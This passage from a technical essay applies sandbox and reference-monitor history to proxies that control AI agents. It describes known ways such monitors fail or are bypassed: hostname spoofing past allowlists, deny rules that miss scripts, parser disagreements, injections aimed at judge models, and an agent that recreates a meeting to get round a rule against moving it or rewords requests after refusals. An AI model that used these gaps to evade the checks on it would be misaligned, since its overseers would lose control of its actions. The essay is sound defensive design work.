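Janus kept its own copy of information the operating system already held, and the copy could be wrong. It recorded the protocol of each network socket when a program created the socket, then relied on that record later, even though the kernel had the correct information. The programmers had overlooked one way a program can change which socket a descriptor refers to, so Janus could use the wrong protocol and allow something its policy forbade. They had significant experience with Unix, and several other people had read the code, but nobody noticed the error until a rewrite several years later.

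Janus also duplicated some of the kernel's logic. To compare file names with its policy, it had to convert each one to a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing it. Janus did this itself and made mistakes, partly because the same path can lead to different places for different processes. Garfinkel concludes that a monitor should avoid duplicating the system's state or code wherever it can use the original.

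Most sandboxes guarded the ordinary calls for opening and changing files, but they could miss indirect ways to read or change them. For example, when a program crashes, the kernel may write a copy of its memory to disk. One process can pass an open file to another, and a system service outside the sandbox may read files for any program that requests them. These paths are easy to miss because the Unix interface is large and has more side effects than most programmers know. Designers therefore have to list every way to reach a resource, including ways that need two processes to cooperate. They can use the graph of routes from the previous section to make this list.

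A **check-to-use gap** is the time between the monitor's check and the action, during which what the monitor checked may change. Janus had this gap because its monitor approved a system call and the kernel, a separate program, then carried it out. The calling thread slept in the meantime, but other processes and the program's other threads (strands of execution that share its memory) kept running and could change the call's arguments, the current directory or the file system.

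Many designers tried to prevent race conditions by working out the full path before checking it. This doesn't eliminate them, because a full path is still a name, and somebody can change what it refers to between the check and the kernel's lookup. Garfinkel advises designers to identify everything a decision depends on and everyone who could change it before the call finishes. Janus had no good way to handle threads and didn't support programs that used them.

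**Restricting a complex interface incorrectly.** A sandbox usually permits some system calls and forbids others. Garfinkel describes how the Janus developers tried to handle symbolic links, which are files that redirect to another path. They considered banning the creation of links to protected files, then banning the creation or renaming of any links, and finally refusing to open files through links. Each rule was plausible but overlooked a case, such as links that already existed or links in the middle of a path. The rules failed because calls that looked harmless on their own could interact. Garfinkel concludes that forbidding calls could not solve this problem in general, and that a sandbox needs some control over how a permitted access takes place.

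**Side effects of refusing a call.** Some server programs start with full administrator rights and soon give up most of them through a system call. If a sandbox refuses that call and the program doesn't check the result, the program keeps running with all its rights, so the refusal makes the system less secure. Garfinkel easily found such programs among the common services of FreeBSD, a Unix system. He recommends either allowing calls that only give up rights or stopping the program. For other sensitive calls, it is often better to give the program a private copy of the resource, so that the call succeeds without affecting anyone else.

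### Four repairs

The simplest way to keep a system call's arguments from changing after the monitor checks them is to copy them. When the Janus module intercepted a call, it copied any file name or network address into kernel memory, let the monitor read that copy, and made the kernel use the same copy to carry out the call. Sandboxed programs cannot write to kernel memory, so the kernel received the same text the monitor had approved. The copying took up about a quarter of the module's code. However, it protects only the text of a file name, and the file system can still change so that the name refers to a different file.

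In *Improving Host Security with System Call Policies*, Provos (2003) extended this idea in a sandbox called Systrace. Systrace resolved all the symbolic links in a file name, stored the result in protected memory, and had the kernel refuse to follow any further links during that call. Provos concluded that evasion was no longer possible, but in *Ostia*, Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum (2004) wrote that no sandbox in which a monitor approves calls that the kernel then carries out had fully solved the check-to-use problem.

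Another repair is to query the kernel. Janus stopped keeping its own socket records and queried the kernel whenever it needed to know a socket's protocol. For file names, the module called the kernel's own path-resolution code on behalf of the program that had made the request. There is then only one record and one set of rules for resolving names, so two versions can't diverge. The change also made the part of Janus that interpreted the policy several hundred lines shorter. Querying the kernel removes copying errors, but a correct answer can still go out of date before the kernel acts.

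Checks inside the kernel can close the gap between approving a file name and opening the file. When a program opens a file, the kernel follows the path to a particular file and then decides whether the program may have it. A check at that moment applies to the file itself, and the name isn't looked up again, so it no longer matters if someone changes what the name refers to. Linux Security Modules is a framework of hooks, places in the kernel's code where developers can attach such checks. In 2003, when the framework was about to become part of Linux, Garfinkel called it an incomplete solution but a good foundation for others.

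Landlock is a more recent sandbox built on these hooks. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) explains that it restricts the file and network access of a chosen set of processes, and that a process needs no special privileges to restrict itself. Its kernel documentation, *Landlock LSM* (Salaün, 2026), adds that a Landlock rule can only tighten the system's other access rules. Because users no longer need an administrator's help to confine a program, Landlock removes one of the objections Goldberg and colleagues had in 1996 to putting their sandbox in the kernel. Their worry about bugs in kernel code remains valid, and Salaün accordingly asks that Landlock's attack surface be as small as possible.

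Ostia uses a broker, a trusted program that carries out operations for another program. A small kernel module prevents the sandboxed program from opening files or network connections itself. When the program tries to open a file, a library in its memory sends the request to the broker. The broker checks the policy, opens the file and passes back the descriptor. The program then reads and writes the file directly.

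In Janus, the monitor checks a file name, and the kernel then uses that name for a program that other processes may be interfering with. In Ostia, a broker both checks the name and opens the file. It uses its own arguments and current directory, so the sandboxed program can't change them partway through. The program receives a descriptor for the open file, and changing the name afterwards has no effect on it. The file system is still shared, so the broker has to open files in a way that ensures the name can't be switched to a different file between the check and the open. Garfinkel and colleagues admit that a careless broker would have the same problem as Janus. But the designers have to get this right only in the broker, and no longer depend on every sandboxed program opening files safely.

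"Ostia: A Delegating Architecture for Secure System Call Interposition" compares Ostia with the second version of Janus. The parts outside the kernel were about the same size, with 3,200 lines for Ostia and 3,000 for Janus. Ostia's kernel module had 200 lines of C and took a few days to write, whereas the Janus module had 1,400 and took many weeks. The size of the kernel module matters more for Anderson's requirement that people be able to analyse the monitor completely, because a bug in the kernel can endanger the whole machine. Ostia's library inside the sandboxed program added another 1,000 lines, but nobody has to trust it, because even if an attacker takes it over, the program still can't open anything without the broker.

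### What Linux's seccomp is for

Linux's seccomp facility lets a process install a small filter in the kernel. For every system call, the filter receives the call's number and argument values. If an argument is the memory address of a file name, the filter can't read the name stored there. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, this restriction protects filters from check-to-use attacks, since they never examine anything that another thread could change. It also means a filter can block all opening of files but can't allow one file and block another.

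The documentation states that "system call filtering isn't a sandbox." It recommends filters as one tool that sandbox developers can use to reduce how much kernel code a program can reach. Rules about a program's logical behaviour, or about where information may flow, also need other mechanisms.

A filter can also hand a call to a supervisor, a separate process that can read the caller's memory to see which file the call refers to. This feature, user notification, looks like a ready-made version of Janus, but the Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* warns that it is "explicitly not intended as a method implementing security policy." Brauner, Cook and Kerrisk added the warning to the manual in *User-space notification can't be used to implement security policy*, after a report from Jann Horn of Google.

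The reason lies in how the supervisor replies. It can let the kernel go ahead with the original call, but the kernel then reads the arguments from the program's memory after the supervisor has inspected them. This is the check-to-use gap of 1996 again. The supervisor can also perform the operation itself and return the result. In the manual's example, a program in a container needs to attach a file system but lacks the privileges, so a more privileged supervisor does it. Since Linux 5.9, the supervisor can also open a file or connection and place the descriptor directly in the program's table, as Ostia's broker did in 2004. User notification is therefore suited to doing work for a program. To use it to restrict a program, a designer has to block the direct route by other means and have the supervisor open files and connections.

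### Catching every call in 2025

The repairs above all assume that the sandbox intercepts every relevant call. *Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues, 2025) found that this is still difficult to do quickly. Linux's tracing facility, ptrace, can catch every system call, but each one requires slow switches between two processes. The fastest alternatives put the interposer in the program's own memory and rewrite the program's machine code, replacing instructions that would start a system call with jumps to the interposer.

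Gómez Moreno and colleagues examined two such interposers, zpoline and lazypoline, and found that both missed calls. The interposer is a library that loads while the program starts, so it misses the system calls made before it loads. Even the simple command that lists files makes over 100 of these. The interposer also misses a few functions, such as reading the clock, that Linux places in each program's memory, where the program can use them without a system call. The interposer can also fail to load, because loading depends on an environment variable that a program may clear when it starts another program. The researchers found this when one of their own test tools accidentally switched off their interposer.

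Rewriting machine code is risky too. Data can happen to contain the same bytes as a system call instruction, and an interposer that rewrites those bytes corrupts the program. If it rewrites code while the program is running, another thread may execute a half-changed instruction.

The K23 interposer combines several methods. During a trial run with harmless inputs, it records which instructions make system calls. It found between 7 and 92 in each of the nine programs tested. When the program runs for real, K23 uses ptrace during start-up, switches off the functions that avoid system calls, and then rewrites only the recorded instructions. For calls from anywhere else, it relies on Syscall User Dispatch, a slower Linux feature that interrupts the program whenever it makes a system call.

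The researchers measured the cost with a system call that does almost nothing, and with 11 demanding server and database workloads:

| Interposer | Time per call (without interposer = 1) | Average performance on the workloads (without interposer = 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| zpoline, basic version | 1.13 | 98.9% |
| lazypoline | 1.38 | 98.3% |
| K23, basic version | 1.28 | 98.6% |
| K23 with all protections | 1.39 | 97.9% |
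| Syscall User Dispatch alone | 15.30 | 56.7% |

K23 catches the calls that zpoline and lazypoline miss, with about the same overhead. The overhead figures cover only interception, because the interposers in the test passed every call on without applying a policy. Applying one would add time. A designer who adds a policy to K23 still has to stop other threads from changing what the policy checked before the kernel uses it.

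K23 is also limited because it shares its memory with the program it watches. In 1996, Goldberg and colleagues ruled out this design because a program can alter anything in its own memory. Gómez Moreno and colleagues assume that a separate mechanism protects K23's internal data, and name several that could. In Anderson's terms, K23 comes close to being "always invoked" but relies on another component to make it "tamper proof".

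### From system calls to agent proxies

A tool gateway or network proxy avoids some of the problems of earlier system call sandboxes because it receives each request as a message and stores it in its own memory. If it forwards the copy it checked, the agent can't change the arguments between the check and the forwarding. The proxy then gets the benefit of Janus's copying without special code. It loses that benefit if it only approves or rejects the request and the harness then sends the original.

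Names inside the message are still a problem. If a proxy approves a request to run the script at a given path, the script's contents can change before it runs. In Janus this gap usually lasted a fraction of a second. With agents it can be much longer, because a person may take minutes to approve a request, and an "always allow" setting keeps the approval in force for weeks while the agent edits files in the same folder. Ostia's solution applies here too. The proxy should obtain the script, check its contents and run that same copy.

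Proxies also repeat the mistake of keeping a second record. A gateway that tries to track a shell's current directory, or the account a browser is logged in to, has to detect every action that could change it, just as Janus did with sockets. But this is harder to fix in a proxy. Janus could query the kernel, and Landlock's checks run inside it. An operator whose agent uses another company's mail service can't install a check there and may not have a reliable way to query its state. Unless the service can enforce limits on the agent's account, the proxy has to evaluate the request from outside the service.

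Some system services read files for any program that requests them. Provos warned that a system call monitor does not detect what such services do, so anyone who lets a program contact one has to know what it can do. A tool server that runs outside an agent's sandbox is very similar, so anyone who lets the agent call it also has to know what it can do.

Systrace was also designed to fail safely. If its monitor stopped, the kernel ended every program the monitor was watching. Any proxy can fail safely if it is the only way out, because nothing gets through while it is down. Claude Code does the opposite by default, running commands without a sandbox when a component is missing.

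Systrace's method of writing policies is much less useful for agents than for ordinary programs. Systrace ran a program, recorded its system calls and permitted those calls in future. One internet provider used it to confine more than 200 users, with policies for about 250 programs. Each program needed 71 different system calls on average, out of the several hundred that Unix offers. The method works because a program's code limits what it will normally do. An agent with a shell chooses different programs and files for each task and can write new programs, so a policy recorded from last week's tasks will block legitimate work this week. If the operator widens the rules until they stop blocking legitimate work, the rules may no longer exclude much.

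Refusals also affect agents differently from ordinary programs. A program's reaction to an error is fixed in its code, so Janus could recognise a stuck program by 100 identical calls. An agent reads the error message and may make a different request each time, so counting identical refusals won't detect that it is still trying. Garfinkel's warning about refusing calls that reduce privileges still applies to agents. If a proxy blocks an agent's script from cancelling a temporary password, and the script ignores the error, the password stays valid.

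The delay from interception matters far less for agents than it did for servers. In Systrace, the monitor took about 38 microseconds to make a decision, roughly a hundred times as long as the simple system call Provos used for the test. At that speed, passing all of AgentBouncer's roughly 28,000 decisions per coding task to a separate process would take about one second in total, in a task that also waits repeatedly for a language model. Speed is therefore a poor reason to put an agent's monitor in the same memory as the programs the agent runs.

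## Does the proxy understand a request as its receiver will?

A proxy can receive every request, forward exactly the copy it checked, and still let through something its rules forbid, because the receiver may interpret the request differently than the proxy does.

Write $P(x)$ for the action that the proxy takes request $x$ to mean, $R(x)$ for the action the receiver performs, and $A$ for the set of permitted actions. The proxy lets $x$ through when $P(x) \in A$, so the check fails when

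$$P(x) \in A \quad \text{but} \quad R(x) \notin A$$

The proxy's log won't reveal the failure, because it records the proxy's interpretation.

### One date, four spellings

Suppose an office is closed on 5 December 2026 and a proxy should refuse any booking for that day. People write the date in several ways:

- 5 December 2026
- December 5th, 2026
- 05 Dec 2026
- 2026-12-05

A rule that compares the text of the request with the last spelling misses the other three. Janus had the same problem with path names. The proxy can avoid it by converting every date to a canonical form, with year, month and day in digits, before comparing. If the proxy also sends the converted date to the booking system, the receiver never has to interpret the other spellings, and the two programs need to agree only about dates in canonical form.

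A British program reads a booking for 05/12/2026 as 5 December, and an American one reads it as May 12. The proxy has to choose a reading before it can convert the date to canonical form, so conversion doesn't resolve the ambiguity. The proxy can find out which reading the booking system uses, refuse the request, or pick a reading and send the date in digits that both programs read the same way. The last option may book the wrong day for the user, but it still enforces the rule about the closed office.

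A rule can also fail even when the proxy and the receiver agree on what every word of a request means. If a rule forbids moving a meeting, an assistant can cancel the meeting and create an identical one a day later. The owner cared about the result, but the rule names an operation, and other operations can usually produce the same result. A rule about the result ("the review stays on Tuesday") covers both moving the meeting and replacing it.

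Claude Code matches some requests more carefully than others. Its rules for fetching web pages ignore capitalization and a trailing dot in a hostname, and its rules for PowerShell, the Windows command language, treat common aliases as the command they stand for. But Anthropic says rules about a tool's other parameters compare the literal text, so a rule that names a model by its short alias doesn't match the same model's full name.

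Some ways of writing an IPv6 address (the newer, longer kind of internet address) could mean either an address alone or an address followed by a port number. According to Anthropic, Claude Code blocks every reading of an ambiguous entry in a deny list, while an ambiguous entry in an allow list never permits more than the user wrote. If $I(x)$ is the set of possible readings of $x$ and $A$ is the set of permitted readings, a cautious proxy allows $x$ only when $I(x) \subseteq A$. However, a deny entry with no valid reading blocks nothing.

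### Rewriting the traffic

Network engineers ran into this problem with intrusion detection systems, which monitor network traffic for signs of attack. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, describe three reasons why such a monitor and the receiving computer may interpret traffic differently. First, the monitor may implement a protocol incompletely. When Ptacek and Newsham tested four commercial systems in 1998, none correctly reassembled fragmented messages. Second, receivers may differ, for example in which data they keep when two overlapping fragments conflict. Third, the monitor may be unable to determine whether a given packet will reach the receiver.

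Of the three problems, better programming can fix only the incomplete implementation. The other two arise because the monitor lacks information about the receiver or the network, and Handley and colleagues stress that it can't get this information from its own analysis, however complete. A tool gateway has the same limitation. It may sit in front of dozens of servers written by different people, and even if it implements the protocol perfectly, it can interpret a request differently from a server that doesn't.

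Their solution was a traffic normaliser, a device that sits in the path of the traffic and rewrites packets so that they can be read in only one way. If contradictory copies of the same data arrive, for example, it can replace the later copies with the first. The monitor and the receiver then get the same data, even if they would have kept different copies.

Handley and colleagues went through the protocol header field by field, found more than 70 such changes, and recorded how each affects the protocol's meaning. Some are harmless, such as clearing padding that every receiver ignores. Others cause problems. For example, each packet carries a limit on how many more machines may forward it. Raising that limit makes the packet far more likely to arrive, but it breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that depends on low limits. They also point out that a normaliser has to keep a record of unfinished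 traffic and can run out of memory. Because it sits in the path, it can then refuse traffic instead of letting it through unchecked, but an attacker may exploit this to cut off legitimate users. It also can't treat everything odd as hostile, because real networks carry a good deal of strange but innocent traffic.

Normalisation also can't resolve some ambiguities, however much effort goes into it. Handley and colleagues explain that if a sender transmits "robot" and marks the "b" as urgent, the receiving application may get either "robot" or "root", depending on its settings. A normaliser without access to those settings can't determine which. They thought this case unlikely to matter in practice, because the protocols they knew kept the same setting for a whole connection. I expect the general problem to be more common for agent proxies, because tools often interpret an argument according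 to local configuration that the proxy never receives.

### Formats simple enough to check

Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus and others developed language-theoretic security from about 2011. This approach tries to prevent disagreement by choosing better formats. It treats the valid inputs to a program as a formal language, a set of strings that a grammar defines. The grammar should be as simple as the job allows, and the program should match the whole input against it before acting on any part, rejecting whatever doesn't match.

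One reason to keep request formats simple is that it can let us check whether the proxy and the receiver accept exactly the same inputs. For regular languages, which a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise, an algorithm can always determine this from the two grammars. Formats for dates and amounts of money are in this class. Such an algorithm also exists for many formats with nesting, such as brackets inside brackets, provided the parser never has to guess which rule applies. No algorithm can do this for context-free grammars in general, which allow such guessing. Engineers can still test two parsers on many inputs, but passing the tests doesn't establish that the parsers agree on every other input.

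Two programs can also accept the same input but interpret it differently. For example, one may read 05/12/2026 as May 12 and the other as December 5. The specification therefore has to define what each field means as well as how to write it.

Operators, however, rarely get to choose what a request looks like. Much of an agent's value comes from using shells, web pages and office documents, which existed long before agents did. The argument is most useful when somebody is designing a new tool for an agent and can still make that choice.

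### What Rice's theorem rules out

Canonical form works for dates because a short procedure can tell whether two spellings mean the same day. No procedure can tell, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no general method can decide from a program's text whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does.

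No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will delete the project's files. For any program Q that only calculates, we can write a second program that runs Q and then, if Q finishes, deletes the files. A perfect checker for deletion could therefore be used to determine whether any given calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that. The theorem concerns machines with unlimited memory, but a real computer has far too many possible states for anyone to check them all.

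So a proxy that receives a script can't have a general procedure for working out what the script will do. This is easy to overread. The theorem leaves at least four things possible:

- A checker can be right about many particular programs, including most short and ordinary ones.
- A checker can refuse every program that it can't show to be safe. It then never approves a harmful one, but it refuses some harmless ones.
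- A monitor can wait until the running program requests the deletion and refuse it then, with no need to predict anything.
- A checker can decide exactly whether a request in a narrow format satisfies a rule, because such a request isn't a program.

### A shell command and a payment

Even with a perfect shell parser, a proxy can determine only which programs a command starts. What those programs do also depends on files, settings and replies from the network.

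According to Anthropic, Claude Code splits a compound command into its parts and checks each one, looks past a fixed set of wrapper programs, and asks for approval when it can't fully parse a command that it might otherwise treat as read-only. Under that check, commands longer than 10,000 characters always need approval. Even so, Anthropic says that a rule denying a command "isn't a security boundary around the program". A rule that denies access to a file covers the built-in file tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognises as file commands, but not a script that opens the file itself. Lecture slides from UT Austin call deny rules based on command text "guardrails against accidents", which seems about right, since they catch the form of a command that the model usually writes.

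Whether a missed match is safe depends on the rule. Claude Code has a list of commands that run outside its sandbox, and Anthropic notes that an entry for Docker doesn't match a script that calls Docker internally. That miss is safe because the script stays in the sandbox. But when a deny rule misses a script in the same way, the script runs. Anthropic recommends the sandbox for limits that have to hold, because the operating system applies them to the running process, regardless of how the command was written.

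Compare a tool that can only make payments. Its request has three typed fields:

| Field | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Payee | An account identifier from an approved list |
| Amount | A whole number of cents, in digits only |
| Currency | EUR |

The limit is 100 euros, so the proxy checks that

$$1 \le \text{amount} \le 10{,}000$$

The format has no separators because "1.000" means one thousand in Germany and one in Britain. The proxy rejects a request with a missing, repeated or extra field. If all three values pass, the proxy writes a new message from them and sends it to the payment service.

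This check always finishes, and it correctly determines whether any possible request is within the limit. It still relies on the payment service reading the amount as cents and doing nothing besides making the payment. An engineer can test both assumptions, since they concern one documented operation. The equivalent assumption for a shell would have to cover every program on the machine.

This makes the agent less flexible, because it can't pay a supplier in dollars until somebody extends the format. The check also doesn't establish that the invoice is genuine, because none of the three fields contains that information.

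### What encryption hides

Without TLS termination, a proxy relays an encrypted stream and can see the destination's address and port, the timing and volume of the traffic, and usually a hostname. A program set up to use the proxy supplies the hostname when it asks for a connection. If the proxy instead intercepts the connection, it can usually find the hostname in the Client Hello, the TLS handshake's first message, which has traditionally been sent unencrypted. With termination, the proxy can also read the request, including the operation and the headers.

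A decision based on the hostname is weaker than one based on content, partly because the client supplies the name. The name doesn't prove which service will handle the request inside the connection. Anthropic and Docker both warn that code may exploit this to reach destinations that the allowlist doesn't permit.

Even an accurate hostname can give a proxy too little information to enforce a rule. A code-hosting site may hold a company's own repository along with those of millions of strangers, and it accepts both uploads and downloads. A proxy that has only the hostname must allow all traffic to the site or block all of it. It needs the rest of the request to enforce a rule such as "upload only to our repository".

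A name also has to be translated into a numerical address before anything can connect. Claude Code's proxy looks up each permitted name and refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses, such as those of services on the user's own machine. Earlier versions connected to whatever address the lookup returned. The proxy skips this check when it forwards traffic through a company's own proxy, because the company's proxy then does the lookup and is the one that can check the address.

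A proxy can decrypt traffic without checking its content. Docker's experimental sandbox of March 2026 terminated TLS by default, but its network rules filtered only by destination. Claude Code's proxy terminates TLS only if an experimental option is turned on. The proxy can then replace a placeholder in an outgoing request with the real password or token, so the command that sent the request never holds it. Anthropic says this option adds no content filtering. Operators who want filtering can substitute their own proxy, but Claude Code's domain lists and approval prompts don't apply to traffic sent there, so the new proxy has to control access to domains too.

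### What termination costs

To terminate TLS, the proxy presents its own certificate in place of the server's, and the client has to trust the authority that issued it. Anyone who steals that authority's key can impersonate almost any site to that client. The proxy also holds passwords, tokens and private documents in readable form, which makes it a more valuable target. The client no longer receives the real server's certificate, so it relies on the proxy to check that certificate properly. All of this enlarges what Anderson calls the trusted computing base.

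Termination also breaks programs that use certificate pinning, meaning they accept only a particular certificate or issuer and reject the proxy's. For these programs, Docker's March 2026 documentation described a bypass that passes the encrypted stream through unread. For each bypassed destination, the proxy falls back to the weaker check of the initial connection's domain and port.

Changing a request is harder than reading it. Requests to Amazon's cloud services carry a signature calculated from their contents, so when Claude Code's proxy inserts real credentials, it has to sign the request again. It can't re-sign streaming uploads and some other kinds of request, and it rejects these by default. On macOS, some common tools written in Go may fail to verify certificates inside the sandbox. To fix this for users who run their own decrypting proxy, Anthropic offers a setting that allows weaker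 network isolation.

Termination removes only the connection's own encryption. If the agent encrypts a file before sending it and the recipient has the key, the proxy gets the full request but still can't read the file. It can refuse content it can't interpret, although that also blocks legitimate encrypted backups.

### Encrypted Client Hello

Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides the hostname that proxies have been reading from the first message. The client encrypts the real name and leaves visible only a public name that many sites can share. The RFC Editor's *RFC 9849 on TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (2026) announced the finished standard on 4 March.

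Many browsers have adopted Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), but few servers have. *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello* (Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues) found 1,106,666 active deployments among 13.4 million domains in February 2025, about 8 percent, and Cloudflare ran 99.99 percent of them. Roughly one in five Firefox users made at least one ECH connection a day in mid-2025. In March 2026, OpenSSL announced that its encryption library, which most servers use, had added ECH. *ECH Is Done, But Can We Make It Work?* (Ristić, 2026) predicted that the new version would take some years to reach operating systems. In August, *Google deploys support for Encrypted Client Hello on Android 17* (Moon, 2026) reported that ECH had reached Google's phones. For agents, the library probably matters more than the browsers or phones, because coding agents mostly connect through command-line tools.

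ECH's effect on a proxy depends on how the proxy gets the hostname. If a program names its destination when it asks the proxy for a connection, ECH doesn't hide that name, but the proxy can no longer compare it with the one in the handshake. If the proxy instead intercepts connections and relies on the handshake for the hostname, it may get only a public name for a site behind Cloudflare. Over a million domains share that name, so the proxy would have to allow or refuse them all together.

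The IETF standard *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* mentions that operators can disable ECH by policy on managed machines, or intercept and decrypt connections. A terminating proxy that doesn't support ECH can still work if the client accepts its certificate for the public name; otherwise the connection may fail. Ristić adds that companies can strip the ECH keys from name lookups and, for now, can also recognise the public name and drop the connection. Blocking every Client Hello with an ECH field would be a mistake, because browsers include a dummy field even in ordinary connections. For a proxy that is the only way out of a sandbox, ECH is more an inconvenience than a defeat. The proxy can refuse connections it can't identify, but it will refuse more legitimate ones as more servers adopt ECH.

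### Asking a model what a request means

A language model can sometimes judge what a request means, which fixed rules can't do. Suppose an agent tries to email a customer list to an outside address. A rule can detect the attachment and the unfamiliar domain, but a model that also has the user's instructions can take into account that the user asked for the list to go to the company's auditor. A model can also recognise that cancelling and recreating a meeting amounts to moving it, even if nobody wrote a rule for that. And it can read a short script and usually give a sensible account of what the script does.

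But the model can also interpret a request differently from the receiver. If it reads only the text of a command, it can't see the files and settings that determine what the command will do. A language model is a program, so Rice's theorem applies to it too. However capable it becomes, it can't judge every script correctly, although it may be right about nearly all the scripts people normally write.

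However, an agent's requests may not be normal. The model judges a request partly on text that the requester wrote. That text may include a prompt injection, an instruction placed there to make a model follow someone else's wishes, and the injection could target the model judging the request. Such an instruction cannot influence a numerical comparison.

The model's verdict is best treated as an estimate with some chance of error. If a judge wrongly approves a harmful request with probability $q$, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval in $n$ attempts is

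$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

With $q = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, this comes to about 63 percent. But real errors aren't independent. A judge may refuse a hundred similar requests for the same good reason, or approve all of them because it misses the same problem in each. Researchers can measure an error rate on a set of test requests, but that rate may not hold for an agent that rewords its request after each refusal. By contrast, an engineer can prove that the payment limit's comparison is right for every amount, and repeated attempts don't improve the agent's chances.

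Operators can combine a model that judges whether a request makes sense with an exact rule that limits what the model's approval can permit. Claude Code does this for network access in auto mode, where a classifier model reviews actions in place of the user. A sandboxed command can include a list of the extra hosts it needs, and the classifier reviews the list together with the command. If the classifier approves, the proxy opens those hosts to that command only, and only while it runs. Hosts on the deny list stay blocked whatever the classifier decides, and no command can add hosts to a list that an administrator has locked.

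## What could even a perfectly placed proxy not enforce?

Suppose an agent can't bypass or tamper with its proxy, and the proxy interprets every request exactly as the receiver does and decides before anything happens. This meets four of the five conditions for controlling an effect. The fifth is that the proxy must have seen enough to determine whether the rule is being followed. Better placement doesn't always help with that, because some rules depend on facts that never reach the proxy, or on what the agent would have done in other circumstances.

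### Two actions that look the same

Let $o(x)$ be everything the proxy can observe about an action $x$, including all earlier requests. The proxy has nothing else to base its decision on, so if

$$o(a) = o(b)$$

it has to treat $a$ and $b$ alike. If the rule permits $a$ and forbids $b$, the proxy gets one of them wrong.

Suppose a company's rule is to pay only for goods that have arrived, and its agent asks to pay an approved supplier 80 euros. The request and the invoice look the same whether or not the goods arrived. The proxy must either allow such payments and sometimes pay for missing goods, or refuse them and leave honest suppliers unpaid.

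Deciding at random doesn't help. If the proxy allows such requests with probability $p$, it wrongly allows $b$ with probability $p$ and wrongly refuses $a$ with probability $1 - p$, so the two error rates always add up to 1. A more capable judge doesn't help either, because it works from the same observations. The company can give the proxy access to the warehouse's delivery records, which makes $o(a)$ and $o(b)$ different, or it can pass the decision to someone who knows what arrived.

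### Rules about a single run

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and stops it just before a violation. Firewalls and reference monitors work this way, as does any agent proxy that can only allow or refuse. Such a monitor doesn't know what the program will do later or what it would have done with different inputs. A rule therefore has to meet three requirements:

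- The monitor can judge each run by itself, without comparing it with others.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a violation through in the hope of a later repair.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

A rule that meets all three is a safety property. If $P$ is the set of runs that the rule permits and $\sigma[..i]$ is the first $i$ steps of run $\sigma$, then

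$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\; \forall \tau: \; \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin P$$

In words, every forbidden run has a beginning that no continuation $\tau$ can turn into an allowed run. Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

Access control is a safety property, because an unauthorised access is a definite event. "Everyone who asks for the service eventually gets it" is not, because however long someone has waited, the service may still come. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property, but a monitor may still be unable to enforce it. In Schneider's example, nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds, and the monitor can't enforce this because time keeps passing after it stops the program. If the rule counts the program's steps instead, the monitor can enforce it, because stopping the program also stops the count. Similarly,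 a proxy can stop an agent from deleting a backup, but it can't make the agent finish one by midnight.

Schneider represents each enforceable rule as a security automaton, a machine that changes state as it reads the program's steps. If the automaton has no transition for the next step, the monitor refuses it. The rule "no sending after reading a secret file" needs two states:

| Current state | Agent reads a secret file | Agent sends something | Agent does anything else |
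|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (start) | Move to Exposed | Stay in Clean | Stay in Clean |
| Exposed | Stay in Exposed | No transition: refuse | Stay in Exposed |

Here is the automaton on a run of five requests:

| Request | State before | Decision | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the project's public notes | Clean | Allow | Clean |
| Send "starting work" | Clean | Allow | Clean |
| Read the payroll file | Clean | Allow | Exposed |
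| Run the tests | Exposed | Allow | Exposed |
| Send "tests passed" | Exposed | Refuse | Exposed |

The proxy needs to store only one bit, which records whether the agent has read a secret file. Schneider's monitors end the program at a violation, while most agent proxies return an error and let the agent continue. According to Schneider, letting a monitor notify the program instead doesn't change which rules it can enforce.

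The automaton blocked the last message although it contained nothing from the payroll file. The automaton also works only if "send" includes every way of sending. Schneider warns that a system may have many, some hard to find, which is the coverage problem again.

### Holding actions back

A proxy can also change or delay actions. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors called edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others.

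Suppose every batch of payments has to end with an audit entry, and a run that stops before the entry breaks the rule. A monitor that can only allow or refuse actions must refuse the first payment, because the agent might stop straight after it, so no batch ever gets through. An edit automaton reports each payment to the agent as sent, but holds it back. When the agent writes the audit entry, the automaton releases the payments and the entry together. If the agent stops before then, no payments go out. This rule isn't a safety property, because a later audit entry repairs the violation that a payment alone creates.

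Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce every safety property and many other rules, provided that a program can decide whether a finite run obeys the rule and that doing nothing is allowed. The automaton holds back actions until the run so far obeys the rule, then releases them. This works when a run that obeys the rule keeps returning to such points, but some rules allow runs that don't. For example, a company might require its agent to return every temporary password eventually. An agent that always requests the next password before returning the last one may comply, but it never reaches a moment when it has returned them all, so the automaton would hold its actions back for ever.

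Some actions also have no effect until they reach the outside world. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, examine what the program does with it, and then unsend the email. KAIROS has the same limit when an agent fetches a web page.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) applies these results to the guardrails of tool-using agents and names four assumptions that may not fully hold for agents. These are that effects can be held back or undone, that actions carry a limited amount of data, that untrusted text doesn't influence what the program proposes, and that the monitor can reliably tell whether a step falls under the rule. Applying a term such as "contains personal data" requires a fallible judge, so any guarantee holds only relative to that judge's verdicts.

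### Rules that compare runs

No monitor that watches a single run can enforce exactly the rule "The secret does not influence what the agent sends", although it sounds much like the automaton's rule.

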